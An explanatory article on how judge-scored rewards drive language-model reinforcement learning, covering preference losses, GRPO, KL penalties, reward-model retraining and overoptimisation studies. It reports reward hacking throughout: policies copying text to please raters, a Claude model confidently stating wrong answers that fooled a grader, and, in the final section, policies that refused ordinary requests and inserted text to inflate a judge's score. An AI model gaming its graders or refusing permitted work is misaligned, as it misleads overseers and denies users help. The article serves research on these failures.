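# Judge-scored rewards and reward changes during AI training

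## How a judge's score becomes a training signal, and what it means to change it

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Later stages turn it into an assistant, and many of them use reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The model in training, seen as a rule that turns prompts into answers, is called the policy.

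For some prompts, a computer can calculate the reward with a mechanical check. For many others, no such check exists, and the reward depends on the opinion of a judge, who may be a person or another model. Developers use judged rewards for qualities such as tone, helpfulness and good writing, and they often change these rewards during training. In *Training Overview*, a chapter of his online textbook, Nathan Lambert points out that standard reinforcement learning treats the reward as a fixed part of the environment, outside the designer's control. With language models, the designer builds the reward and so can change it during a training run, between runs, or between generations of models.

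### Checked answers and judged answers

When a maths problem has a known final answer, the model's answer scores 1 if it is equivalent to the known one and 0 otherwise, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes the rule. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek says the model must put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a program can find it and compare it. For programming problems, a compiler runs the code against test cases. These scores are called verifiable rewards. DeepSeek uses them wherever it can because they resist manipulation, but a check of the final answer covers only that answer, so a correct number at the end of faulty reasoning still scores 1.

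An essay has no single correct answer to check against. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives humour as its example of a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. People also disagree about such things more than one might expect. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI experiment, people picked the best of four short texts. Two of the paper's authors picked the same one about 60% of the time, where chance would give 25%. Pairs of hired raters agreed 38% of the time on which text was the most cheerful and 46% on which was the best summary. These rates are above chance, so the judgments carry some signal, but there is no fact that can settle a disagreement between raters.

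In the case between these two, a correct solution exists but an answer can express it in many ways. DeepSeek has a model decide whether such an answer matches the reference solution. That model scores without a reference only for tasks such as creative writing. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) compares a simple rule, which looks for the reference label inside the answer, with a judge model, which reads both and gives a verdict. The verdict is either a 0 or 1, or a "soft" score between them, taken from the probability of the first token (word fragment) of the judge's output.

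A reference solution leaves the judge less to decide, but a judge is still needed. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes how the company tested its training monitors on known cases of reward hacking, which means raising the score in ways that do not improve the intended quality. In one case that the monitors did not reliably catch, the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepted it. Rewards of this middle type therefore belong with judged rewards whenever comparing an answer with the reference takes judgement.

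Training always optimises a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality that the developer wants. The summaries in the 2019 experiment show how far the two can differ. Ziegler and colleagues told raters to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and a rater in a hurry can spot them at once. The trained models copied whole sentences 71% of the time when summarising Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles, and raters preferred the results to summaries written by people in 96% and 84% of cases. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the company's own account of the work, reports that the researchers disagreed, judging the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Further training can lower true quality while the proxy reward still rises, which is called overoptimisation.

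### From comparisons to scores

People cannot read every answer a policy writes. The 2019 experiment generated 2 million answers per training run but had at most 60,000 human labels. Researchers therefore use the labels to train a reward model, a second network that predicts the score an answer would get.

The labels are usually comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues first asked for ratings from 1 to 10 and gave up on them: two good raters would use the scale differently, and ratings drifted during training as raters got used to the policy's changing output. To turn comparisons into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model of preference. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives the training loss from it. Write σ for the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model assumes that a judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A)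 − r(B)), where r is the score. Making the observed choices as probable as possible then means minimising, over all pairs,

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen answer is 2 points below. Training therefore pushes hardest on the pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves each predicted preference unchanged, and a reward model's 7 has no meaning by itself. The 2019 experiment applied the same idea to choices among four texts, using four scores instead of two.

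### From scores to updates

The update needs one more step, from the score to the advantage: how much better an answer did than others to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a now common way to compute it, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, 64 in that work, and each answer's advantage is

advantage = (r − mean) / std

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group's scores. Every token of the answer gets the same advantage. A positive value makes the answer more likely, a negative one less likely.

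Suppose four answers score 2, 4, 6 and 8. The mean is 5, and the squared distances from it (9, 1, 1 and 9) average 5, so the standard deviation is about 2.24. Dividing each score's distance from the mean by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. This follows the convention in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides the sum of the squared distances by the number of answers. Dividing by one less than the number of answers gives advantages of −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16. *OR Else* (2026) says the estimate depends on this choice, among other things, including group size and the diversity of the rewards.

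| Scores | Advantages | Change from the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | none |
| 102, 104, 106, 108 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | constant added |
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | multiplied by 10 |
| 2, 4, 8, 6 | −1.34, −0.45, 1.34, 0.45 | order |
| 2, 4, 6, 20 | −0.85, −0.57, −0.28, 1.70 | spacing |
| −2, −4, −6, −8 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | sign |

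If the judge lowers all four scores by the same amount, or marks out of 100 instead of 10, the update stays the same. (Rescaling does affect the update if the scores become tiny, because implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) For training purposes, a target change is one that alters the order of the answers or their relative spacing. In the fifth row, the order is unchanged, but the third answer goes from encouraged to discouraged because one rival now scores far higher.

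Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences between scores, which matters particularly for judged rewards. If all four answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal. But if three answers score 5.0 and one scores 5.1, the advantages are −0.58 for each of the three and 1.73 for the other, the same as for a maths problem with three wrong answers and one right one. A difference of a tenth of a point, which may be only noise in the judge's scoring, then moves the policy as much as the difference between right and wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the preprint edition of Lambert's textbook, notes the equivalent effect for checked answers, where questions that the policy almost always or almost never gets right have a low standard deviation and so yield larger advantages.

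### The KL penalty

A policy free to chase a reward model's score will wander into text that the reward model has never seen, where its scores mean little. The usual restraint is the KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of a reference model, typically the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.) Ziegler and colleagues subtracted the charge from the score:

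R = r − β · log( π / ρ )

Here π is the probability that the policy gives the answer, ρ is the probability that the reference model gives it, and β sets the size of the penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as likely, the penalty is 2.3β. For news summaries β was 0.1, so the penalty would be 0.23, on a scale where scores initially had a standard deviation of 1.

In that experiment, the penalty kept some variety in the output and held the policy within the range where the reward model was valid. It was also part of the task, because raters judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty for coherence. Without it, the policy wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue more generally, in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, that maximising reward alone is a flawed objective for a language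 model because it collapses the range of outputs.

The best policy under this formula gives each answer a probability proportional to ρ · e^(r/β). Adding a constant to the scores still makes no difference, but multiplying them now does. Suppose the reference model finds two answers equally likely and their scores differ by 0.2. With β at 0.1, the better answer ends up about 7 times as likely as the other, and doubling all the scores makes it about 55 times as likely. Doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β, so a new reward model with a wider spread of scores can let the policy move further from the reference model, even if it ranks every answer as the old one did. The 2019 experiment rescaled its reward model for this reason.

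GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* defines it, avoids the problem by standardising the scores first and penalising divergence in a separate term. Some recipes omit that term, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains on maths. It uses a rule-based verifier, so there is no reward model for the policy to push beyond the outputs it can score reliably.

### Why the older method reacts differently

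The 2019 experiment used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which remains in use. PPO and GRPO both limit how far one update can move the policy, but they compute the baseline differently. According to *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), PPO estimates advantages with a learned value function, a network that predicts how much reward to expect. An answer's advantage is roughly its score minus that prediction. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes how this network is trained, by regression towards the returns of answers the policy has already produced. Its predictions therefore reflect past rewards and become outdated when the reward changes.

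Suppose the value network predicts 5 in the earlier example, where the scores were 2, 4, 6 and 8. If the judge becomes 3 points harsher on everything, the scores become −1, 1, 3 and 5. GRPO computes the same advantages as before. PPO subtracts the old prediction and gets −6, −4, −2 and 0, so it discourages three answers and neither encourages nor discourages the best one. This distortion lasts until the regression has brought the prediction down to 2. Many implementations standardise advantages across a batch of prompts, which cancels a shift common to all the prompts but not one that affects only some of them, such as when the judge becomes harsher on essays but not on maths.

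GRPO doesn't store old scores, so a new target takes full effect with the first batch. But the old reward can still limit what the policy learns. Both methods learn mainly from on-policy data, which are answers that the current policy, or a very recent copy of it, has just written. If training on the old reward has already stopped the policy from producing some kind of answer, the new judge will have no answers of that kind to score, even if it would rate them highly.

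### Kinds of target change

Developers change targets for different reasons and at different times.

- Retraining the judge. As the policy changes, a reward model trained on its earlier answers becomes a poorer guide. Ziegler and colleagues retrained theirs 19 times inside a single run, on fresh human labels. *DeepSeekMath* describes rounds in which the reward model trains on the policy's latest answers plus 10% older data, after which the current policy also becomes the new reference model for the KL penalty. That second step moves the restraint along with the target.

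- Adding or reweighting signals. Many rewards are sums. In *AutoRule* (2025) a judge model marks each of a list of rules as met or not met, and the total reward is the share of rules met, plus a reward model's score, minus a KL penalty. Multiplying the whole sum by 2 would leave GRPO's advantages alone, but multiplying one part does not. Let one answer get 1.0 for rules and 0.2 from the reward model, and another 0.5 and 0.6. The first leads by 1.2 to 1.1. Double the weight of the reward model and the second leads by 1.7 to 1.4. Additions can also come late: after staff had tried an early version of Claude Mythos Preview inside the company, Anthropic added training environments that provoke and penalise behaviour such as destructive workarounds. That change fell within the development of one model generation.

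- Scheduling them. Here the change is planned, and it falls between stages in the training of one model. Lambert describes Tülu 3, an open recipe that trains first on preferences and then on verifiable rewards. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes something closer to the reverse, a reasoning stage on 3,995 problems with verifiers and, later, a general stage that covers more than 20 kinds of task, each with its own scoring criteria.

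- Rewriting the criteria. A developer may reword the instructions to raters, or edit a rubric, a weighted list of criteria that a judge marks one by one. Telling the raters of 2019 to penalise copying would have been such a change. The drift in their 1-to-10 ratings had a similar effect inside a run, with nobody having rewritten anything.

- Patching. When Anthropic finds a reward hack, it looks for the root cause, such as an incorrect reward signal or a weakness in the training environment, and fixes that. It screens environments before training starts and fixed numerous faults at that point, but some got through and the model trained on them.

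- Removal. Dropping a signal ends its pressure on the policy. It does not by itself undo what the policy has learned, since nothing in the update pushes the other way unless another signal or the KL penalty does.

- Error. A technical fault let reward code read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. The same fault affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it spanned model generations. Anthropic does not know whether it significantly changed how the latest model reasons.

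### The flipped sign of 2019

The best-known error of this kind happened in the OpenAI experiment, where one task was to continue a passage of fiction in a positive and happy way. While reorganising their code, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. They don't mention the sign changing partway through the run. Their account fits a run that had the bug from the first step, which would make this a change between runs.

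A reversed reward would normally give itself away. Reversing the whole of R turns the KL penalty into a bonus: the policy earns more the further it moves from the reference model, and it soon writes gibberish that anyone would notice. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL term. The authors' description is brief, and it makes sense only if the two reversals cancelled for that term, leaving

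R = −r − β · log( π / ρ )

The penalty for departing from natural language was back in place, and only the reward had the wrong sign. The best policy under this formula gives each answer a probability proportional to ρ · e^(−r/β), so it produces ordinary fluent text but favours whatever the reward model scored lowest.

The instructions told raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if its mood was cheerful, so the reward model scored such text lowest. Because of the bug, the policy quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers found the bug remarkable because it produced "maximally bad output" instead of the gibberish one would expect. They were asleep while the model trained and found out only when the run had finished. They proposed a counterpart to the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which lets any worker stop the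 production line. With such a mechanism, any rater who saw what the model was writing could have halted the training.

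## Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's answers move away from those the reward model was trained on. It scores some answers too high and others too low, and optimisation makes the overrated answers more common and the underrated ones rarer. The reward model can therefore stay accurate on its original test set while becoming less reliable on the answers the policy now produces. The obvious remedy is to collect comparisons between the policy's current answers and retrain the reward model on them.

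### Fresh comparisons against early ones

The classic evidence for this remedy comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used video games and simulated robots. It trained agents without giving them the game's score. Instead, a person watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picked the one in which better things happened. A network called the reward predictor learned from these choices, and the agent trained on its predictions. Playing, labelling and fitting the predictor happened at the same time, so the agent's reward changed continually within a single run.

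For the Atari games, 500 comparisons came from an untrained agent at the start. The rest were collected during training, at a rate that fell to about half its initial level by 5 million frames. The predictor trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that the growing number of old labels would not outweigh the new ones. The team preferred policy-gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO, because they cope better when the reward changes.

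Christiano and colleagues then collected all the comparisons at the beginning and none later. For this test the labels came from the game's real score, so the judge made no mistakes and any failure came from the predictor. The agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and they kept up extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. Christiano and colleagues think the predictor had captured only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player misses the ball constantly and rarely scores, so the predictor probably learned a lot about missing from early clips but little about winning points.

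### The overoptimisation curves

In Pong, anyone can compare the predicted reward with the real score, but written answers have no such score, and tracking their true quality through a whole run would take a very large number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of the true judge. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scored answer in each pair as preferred, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised against a small model and recorded the large model's scores for the results. The small model stayed fixed throughout, so the resulting curves describe training without any target change.

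They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the best, without any change to the policy's parameters. The alternative was reinforcement learning with PPO. In both cases they measured how far the output had moved from the initial policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted a curve to the reference judge's score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

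reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

R is the gain in true quality over the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. On the best-of-n curve with a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain is 0.75 at d = 1, peaks at 1 when d = 2, falls back to 0.75 at d = 3, and reaches zero at d = 4. Beyond d = 4, the answers are worse than the starting policy's, even though the proxy reward used to select them is still rising.

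For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so each distance d corresponds to a number of answers n. The peak at d = 2 takes about 150 answers per prompt, and the return to the starting level at d = 4 takes about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose their formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000, where it still predicted well.

The reinforcement learning curve turns down more gently. It peaks at log d = a/b − 1 and returns to its starting level at log d = a/b, where d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak, compared with twice for best-of-n. The formula fails very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinite slope. Reinforcement learning also needs much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a given KL value does not mean the same amount of optimisation in both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization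 in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality, found that the same curve fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues conclude that random error in the scores doesn't explain why quality eventually falls. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an independent random error, and that quality and error vary equally and both follow a bell curve. Picking high scores then picks lucky errors along with good answers, so an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. Quality would rise half as fast as the score, but it would keep rising. They expect the fall to come mainly from the policy moving away from the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without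 limit, which stops being true once the policy writes answers longer than any in the data.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so true quality peaked later and higher. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Making the policy larger barely changed where the peak fell. A KL penalty did not improve true quality at a given distance. It acted like stopping the run early, though the authors warn that this result may depend on their settings.

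Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate what retraining would achieve. Divide the distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, so that every round covers d/k. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the total is

R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

Using k rounds adds b·d·log k to the gain. With a = 1 and b = 0.25 again, and d = 20, one round gives a gain of 5.0, two give 8.5, three give 10.5 and four give 12.0. Each new round adds less than the last. Retraining also does not change a, so the part of the error that comes from picking lucky scores returns in every round. These results are calculated, and the paper leaves the experiment to others.

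### Four rounds of retraining

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) retrained the reward model over several rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a reference judge with 7 billion parameters chose between the answers. They trained a new reward model on those choices and kept it fixed while PPO optimised a policy against it for 6,000 steps. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or 160 million. Most configurations ran for four rounds with eight random seeds.

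The researchers varied what one round handed to the next.

| Carried forward | Options | Outcome by the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | the latest only; a sample from all rounds, the same size as one round; all of them | keeping all of them worked best |
| Reward models | the latest only; the mean of all their scores; the lowest of their scores; one model with averaged parameters | little difference at 70 million parameters; the mean and the lowest score improved markedly at 160 million |
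| Starting policy | the base policy; a blend of the last round's start and end; the last round's end | the base policy was the most robust, the last round's end the least |

When all comparisons were kept and the policy was restarted each time, the gap between the proxy reward and the reference judge's score narrowed from round to round. In the first round, true quality collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 and fell below its starting level. By the fourth round, it stayed above that level even at high divergence, however the comparisons were combined.

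Part of the improvement comes from having more data, since a reward model that keeps every comparison has four times as many by the fourth round. But the version trained only on the latest comparisons had no more data in round four than in round one, and it also avoided the collapse. Comparisons of current answers therefore help beyond adding data, and keeping the old ones helps further. Christiano and colleagues instead dropped old labels once they had 3,000. Their agents never returned to the behaviour in the early clips, whereas a policy that restarts from the base model goes through its earlier behaviour again in every round.

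For most methods, the gains became small after three rounds. The logarithm in Gao's formula predicts roughly this, and the narrowing gap also leaves less to gain. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every configuration. Because averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers, Wolf and colleagues also put the scores from the reward model and the reference judge on a common scale and compared their full distributions. In every round, the two distributions became more alike at first, then diverged as the policy moved further from its starting point.

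The starting policy made the biggest difference. Of two versions that both sampled comparisons from all rounds, the one that restarted from the base policy improved every time. The other continued from the previous policy, overoptimised again in round two and never recovered. Its average true score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. The paper attributes this to a loss of entropy, meaning that prolonged optimisation had left little variety in the policy's output. Even a better reward model then has few different answers to compare. A KL penalty measured from the new starting point does not help either, since it holds the policy close to the behaviour that needs to change.

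Blending is a compromise that starts each new round from a weighted average of the policy's parameters at the start and end of the previous round. This version improved steadily on average, and more so with the larger reward model, but seeds that had overoptimised badly did not recover. Restarting from the base also has drawbacks, because it discards the earlier rounds' computation and limits how far the policy can improve. Wolf and colleagues did not test *DeepSeekMath*'s method of carrying the latest policy forward, but their results suggest that it depends on stopping each round before serious overoptimisation sets in.

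The models were small, and 1,000 instructions per round is below the threshold at which Gao's reward models began to learn much. If the same threshold applies, the first reward model was weak, leaving more room for improvement than a developer with more data would have.

Repeated rounds of retraining are also not guaranteed to converge. Ideally, they would end with a reward model that stays the same after the policy has optimised against it and the developer has retrained it on the results. The known proof that repeated retraining reaches such a point requires, among other things, that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues note that PPO generally breaks this condition.

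### Retraining on known exploits

An approach that takes fewer resources is to list the faults the policy has exploited and train the reward model to penalize them. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, where they trained a far larger policy, from the Qwen3.5 family, to reply to patients as a counsellor. The reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' annotations. With that reward alone, the policy's score on MindEval, an outside benchmark of counselling conversations, rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37, while the proxy reward kept climbing. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, which is harmless in any one reply but sounds formulaic when most replies do it.

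The team had identified 20 such behaviours using another method, in which a language model writes new penalties during the run. They made about 15,000 new comparisons from the recorded answers. In each pair, the preferred answer scored in the top quarter under the old reward model and triggered no penalties, while the rejected answer triggered at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 or so comparisons, retrained the reward model and started a new policy run, so the reward changed between runs.

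The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising, and the behaviours that emerged were mostly different from the earlier ones. Accuracy on the reward model's test set had barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, so test accuracy is evidently a poor guide to how reliable a reward model will remain under optimisation.

This is a weaker form of retraining than a full new round. No psychologist judged the new pairs, and the old reward model helped choose the preferred answers, so any fault missing from the list could survive or grow stronger. Baldo and colleagues also retrained only once. Their result is compatible with the gains Wolf and colleagues found, but it counts against the hope that a developer can find a reward model's faults in one run and fix the problem in the next.

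### Updating the reward model inside the run

If a reward model becomes outdated gradually, updating it gradually seems better than waiting for the end of a round, but fully retraining it at every step would take too much computation. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, reduce the computation by freezing the language model inside the reward model and updating only two small parts at each training step. One is the scoring head, which turns the model's internal representation of an answer into a number. The other is a new module that takes as input the policy's hidden states, the activations the policy produces while processing the answer. The idea is that these activations change with the policy and carry information about quality that the reward model does not get from the text alone.

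The method, called R2M, uses no new labels. For each prompt, it treats the highest-scoring answer as preferred to the lowest-scoring one. Late in training, the answers to a prompt become so similar that their scores nearly coincide, so an extra term in the loss widens the differences between scores.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5%. With a smaller policy, it raised the win rate on summaries of Reddit posts from 75.3% to 81.6%. The original reward model agreed with 72.3% of held-out preference labels. Adding the untrained module lowered this to 69.2%, but it rose to 78.6% by the end of the run.

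When a reward model trains on its own rankings, any pair it ranks wrongly becomes a wrong label, so it is odd that this training should improve it. Huang and colleagues also updated the scoring head on self-made labels without the hidden states. In chat this helped somewhat, giving 31.0%, but in summarisation it reduced the win rate to 66.9%, from 75.3% with a reward model that never changed. When they replaced the hidden states in the full method with random noise, the chat result fell to 25.4%. The benefit therefore seems to come from the hidden states, while self-labelling by itself can do harm. The paper reports that R2M policies moved further from the reference model and ended up better, which fits a delayed peak. It does not plot true quality against distance, as Gao and colleagues did, so it does not show where the peak now is.

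In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the reward model similarly learns at each step from a group of the policy's current answers, using the group's average score as an anchor. It then supplies the rewards for the next update.

Neither method consults a judge during training. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, do so after every batch of 64 prompts. Working at Google DeepMind with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, they compared several schedules with equal numbers of labels:

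- Offline: collect every comparison from the initial policy, train one reward model, then optimise.
- Periodic: collect 400 batches, or 25,600 comparisons, retrain on everything gathered so far, restart the policy from its initial parameters and repeat.
- Online: after each batch, adjust the reward model and then the policy, and restart neither.

Both the periodic and online schedules did much better than the offline one. The best results came from an online version that used 100 small scoring networks and selected the pair of answers they disagreed about most for judging. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched what the offline schedule achieved with 200,000. The paper also projects that a million labels would match a billion under the offline schedule, but this extrapolates far beyond the data. Christiano and colleagues had tried a cruder version of selecting pairs by disagreement,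 with three predictors, and it made results worse on some tasks.

The online schedule carries its policy forward from batch to batch, an approach that failed badly for Wolf and colleagues. In earlier online algorithms, performance "tanks" after some number of batches. Asghari and colleagues prevented this, without lowering the learning rate, by adding a small constant to every training signal. In their method, an answer with a 70% chance of winning its comparison gets a signal of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and its rival gets −0.2. With a constant of 0.05, for illustration, the signals become 0.25 and −0.15, so training on balance encourages what the policy writes. Timing may also help explain the difference from the four-round experiment, in which the policy trained for 6,000 steps on one reward model before any correction. The online schedule makes a correction after each batch, so errors have less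 time to spread.

### Old judges and newer models

Developers often reuse a judge for the next generation of models, whose answers may differ from the judge's training data more than answers would after any single training run. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested how this affects the judge's accuracy. Their judges were language models that wrote an explanation before choosing between two answers. The questions were olympiad-style maths problems with known answers, and each pair contained one correct and one incorrect solution by the same model. The older, weaker models solved 17–26% of the problems, and the newer, stronger ones solved 42–50%.

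The researchers trained three judges by three methods each, on the older models' answers. All nine were less accurate on the newer models' answers than on the older ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. This could be because the judges were out of date or because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. However, judges trained on the newer answers were better at judging them than those trained on the older answers in all nine cases, by up to 7.6 points. Eight of those nine were also less accurate on the older answers than on the newer ones, which would be strange if newer answers were just harder to judge. Judges therefore seem to be less accurate when they score answers from older or newer models than those they were trained on.

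Accuracy fell less when judges scored answers older than their training data. A judge trained on new answers did almost as well on old answers as a judge trained on the old ones, and sometimes better. Training an existing judge further on newer answers, instead of starting again, made its accuracy more even across old and new answers. Nearly all the judges were also less accurate on questions absent from their training, by as much as 10.2 points, so updating only the answers in a judge's training data solves just part of the problem.

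Singh and colleagues could measure this because their questions had known answers. With judged rewards, an old judge can only be checked against further judgments. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving a chat product over successive versions, reports figures from such a setting. Its reward models predicted users' or annotators' preferences in later batches of data with only about 55–60% accuracy for fixed conversations and 50–55% for interactive ones, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on a batch improved once the reward model's training set included it. The team had deliberately kept its annotation guidelines nearly constant, so a change in how they defined quality is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

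### The price of fresh labels and the limits of simulated ones

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues could get fresh labels cheaply. They put the roughly five hours of labour for 5,000 labels at $36, at the US minimum wage, and the computation for one Atari run at about $25. Anyone can tell which of two Pong clips is better, but comparing two replies to a patient takes a clinician, and longer or more technical answers take more of an expert's time. People also do not work at the steady pace that a training run requires. Christiano and colleagues found that uneven labelling could concentrate the labels on a narrow part of the agent's behaviour, and they attributed one robot's irregular progress to a contractor who departed from the schedule.

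Old labels can partly substitute for new ones. In *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, Krishna and Sahoo (2024) paused training, searched an existing set of 75,000 comparisons for the 2,000 whose answers most resembled the policy's current output, and refitted the reward model on those. After two rounds, the resulting policies won 53–59% of comparisons against a policy whose reward model had used 2,000 random examples. Against a policy whose reward model had used all 75,000, two of the four variants won 55% and the other two won 41%. This is weak evidence at most, because the policy was GPT-2 with 345 million parameters and a language model decided the winners. The method also has no relevant comparisons to use once the policy's output no longer resembles any answers in the existing set.

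Most of the evidence on retraining comes from experiments with a simulated judge, including those by Gao and colleagues, Wolf and colleagues, and Asghari and colleagues. These experiments would hardly have been affordable with human judges. But a simulated judge answers immediately, and its scores aren't affected by fatigue or by changes of opinion over the months. It is also a reward model with its own training data, so its scores for answers far from that data are extrapolations, which the experiment treats as correct. It may share errors with the smaller models that learn from it, and Gao and colleagues mention such correlation as a reason their results might not transfer. Asghari and colleagues used the same simulator to label the training data and to decide the final win rates, so their tenfold saving is in predicting that simulator's judgments. The simulator did learn from real human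 feedback, but the experiment doesn't show whether people would see the same improvement.

Retraining brings the reward model closer to the judge, and if the judge's choices differ from the intended quality, it also brings the policy closer to the judge's mistakes. None of these experiments can detect that difference, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. The same problem appeared in OpenAI's 2019 summarisation experiment, where retraining on fresh human labels did not stop the copying, because the raters rewarded it.

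## Judges that reason before scoring: the Meta and Yale experiment of 2026

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale tested whether a judge that writes out its reasoning before scoring provides a better reward than one that scores an answer straight away. A reference judge gave higher scores to policies trained with the reasoning judge. But when the team read the highest-scoring policy's answers, they found that the reference judge had mistakenly rewarded it for refusing ordinary requests and adding text meant to raise its score.

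### The set-up

The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored each answer with a whole number from 0 to 9, and its instructions gave priority to how faithfully the answer carried out the user's request. In preliminary runs, the models being trained had produced answers designed to influence the judge. The team therefore marked where each answer began and ended, and told the judge to treat any attempt to influence it as a sign of very poor quality.

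On about 164,000 examples scored this way, the team trained judges from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning along with its scores, which is known as distillation. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

1 − (error)² / 81

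where the error is the distance from the reference judge's score. A judge that is 3 points off gets 0.89, and one that gives no valid score gets −1. This stage mainly taught the judges to finish in the right format. Because reasoning is expensive, the reasoning judges stopped at 8 billion parameters.

Each judge then supplied the reward for training policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, starting from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen3-4B. To get finer rewards, the team averaged the ten possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it, so a judge split evenly between 7 and 8 gave 7.5. The judge stayed fixed during each run, so the experiment compares targets across runs but does not test a switch from one to another.

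### Similar agreement, opposite outcomes

Before training any policies, the team measured how well each judge agreed with the reference judge on 738 held-out examples. They used Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 0 means chance agreement and 100 means perfect agreement. The 14B non-reasoning judge scored 87.8, and the 4B and 8B reasoning judges scored 85.9 and 89.3. A developer going by this test would probably choose the 14B judge over the 4B one.

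Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while the reference judge's scores rose and then fell, as in Gao's overoptimisation curves. With larger judges, the reference scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. They also fell when the team added a KL penalty, which it tried at four strengths with the 14B judge.

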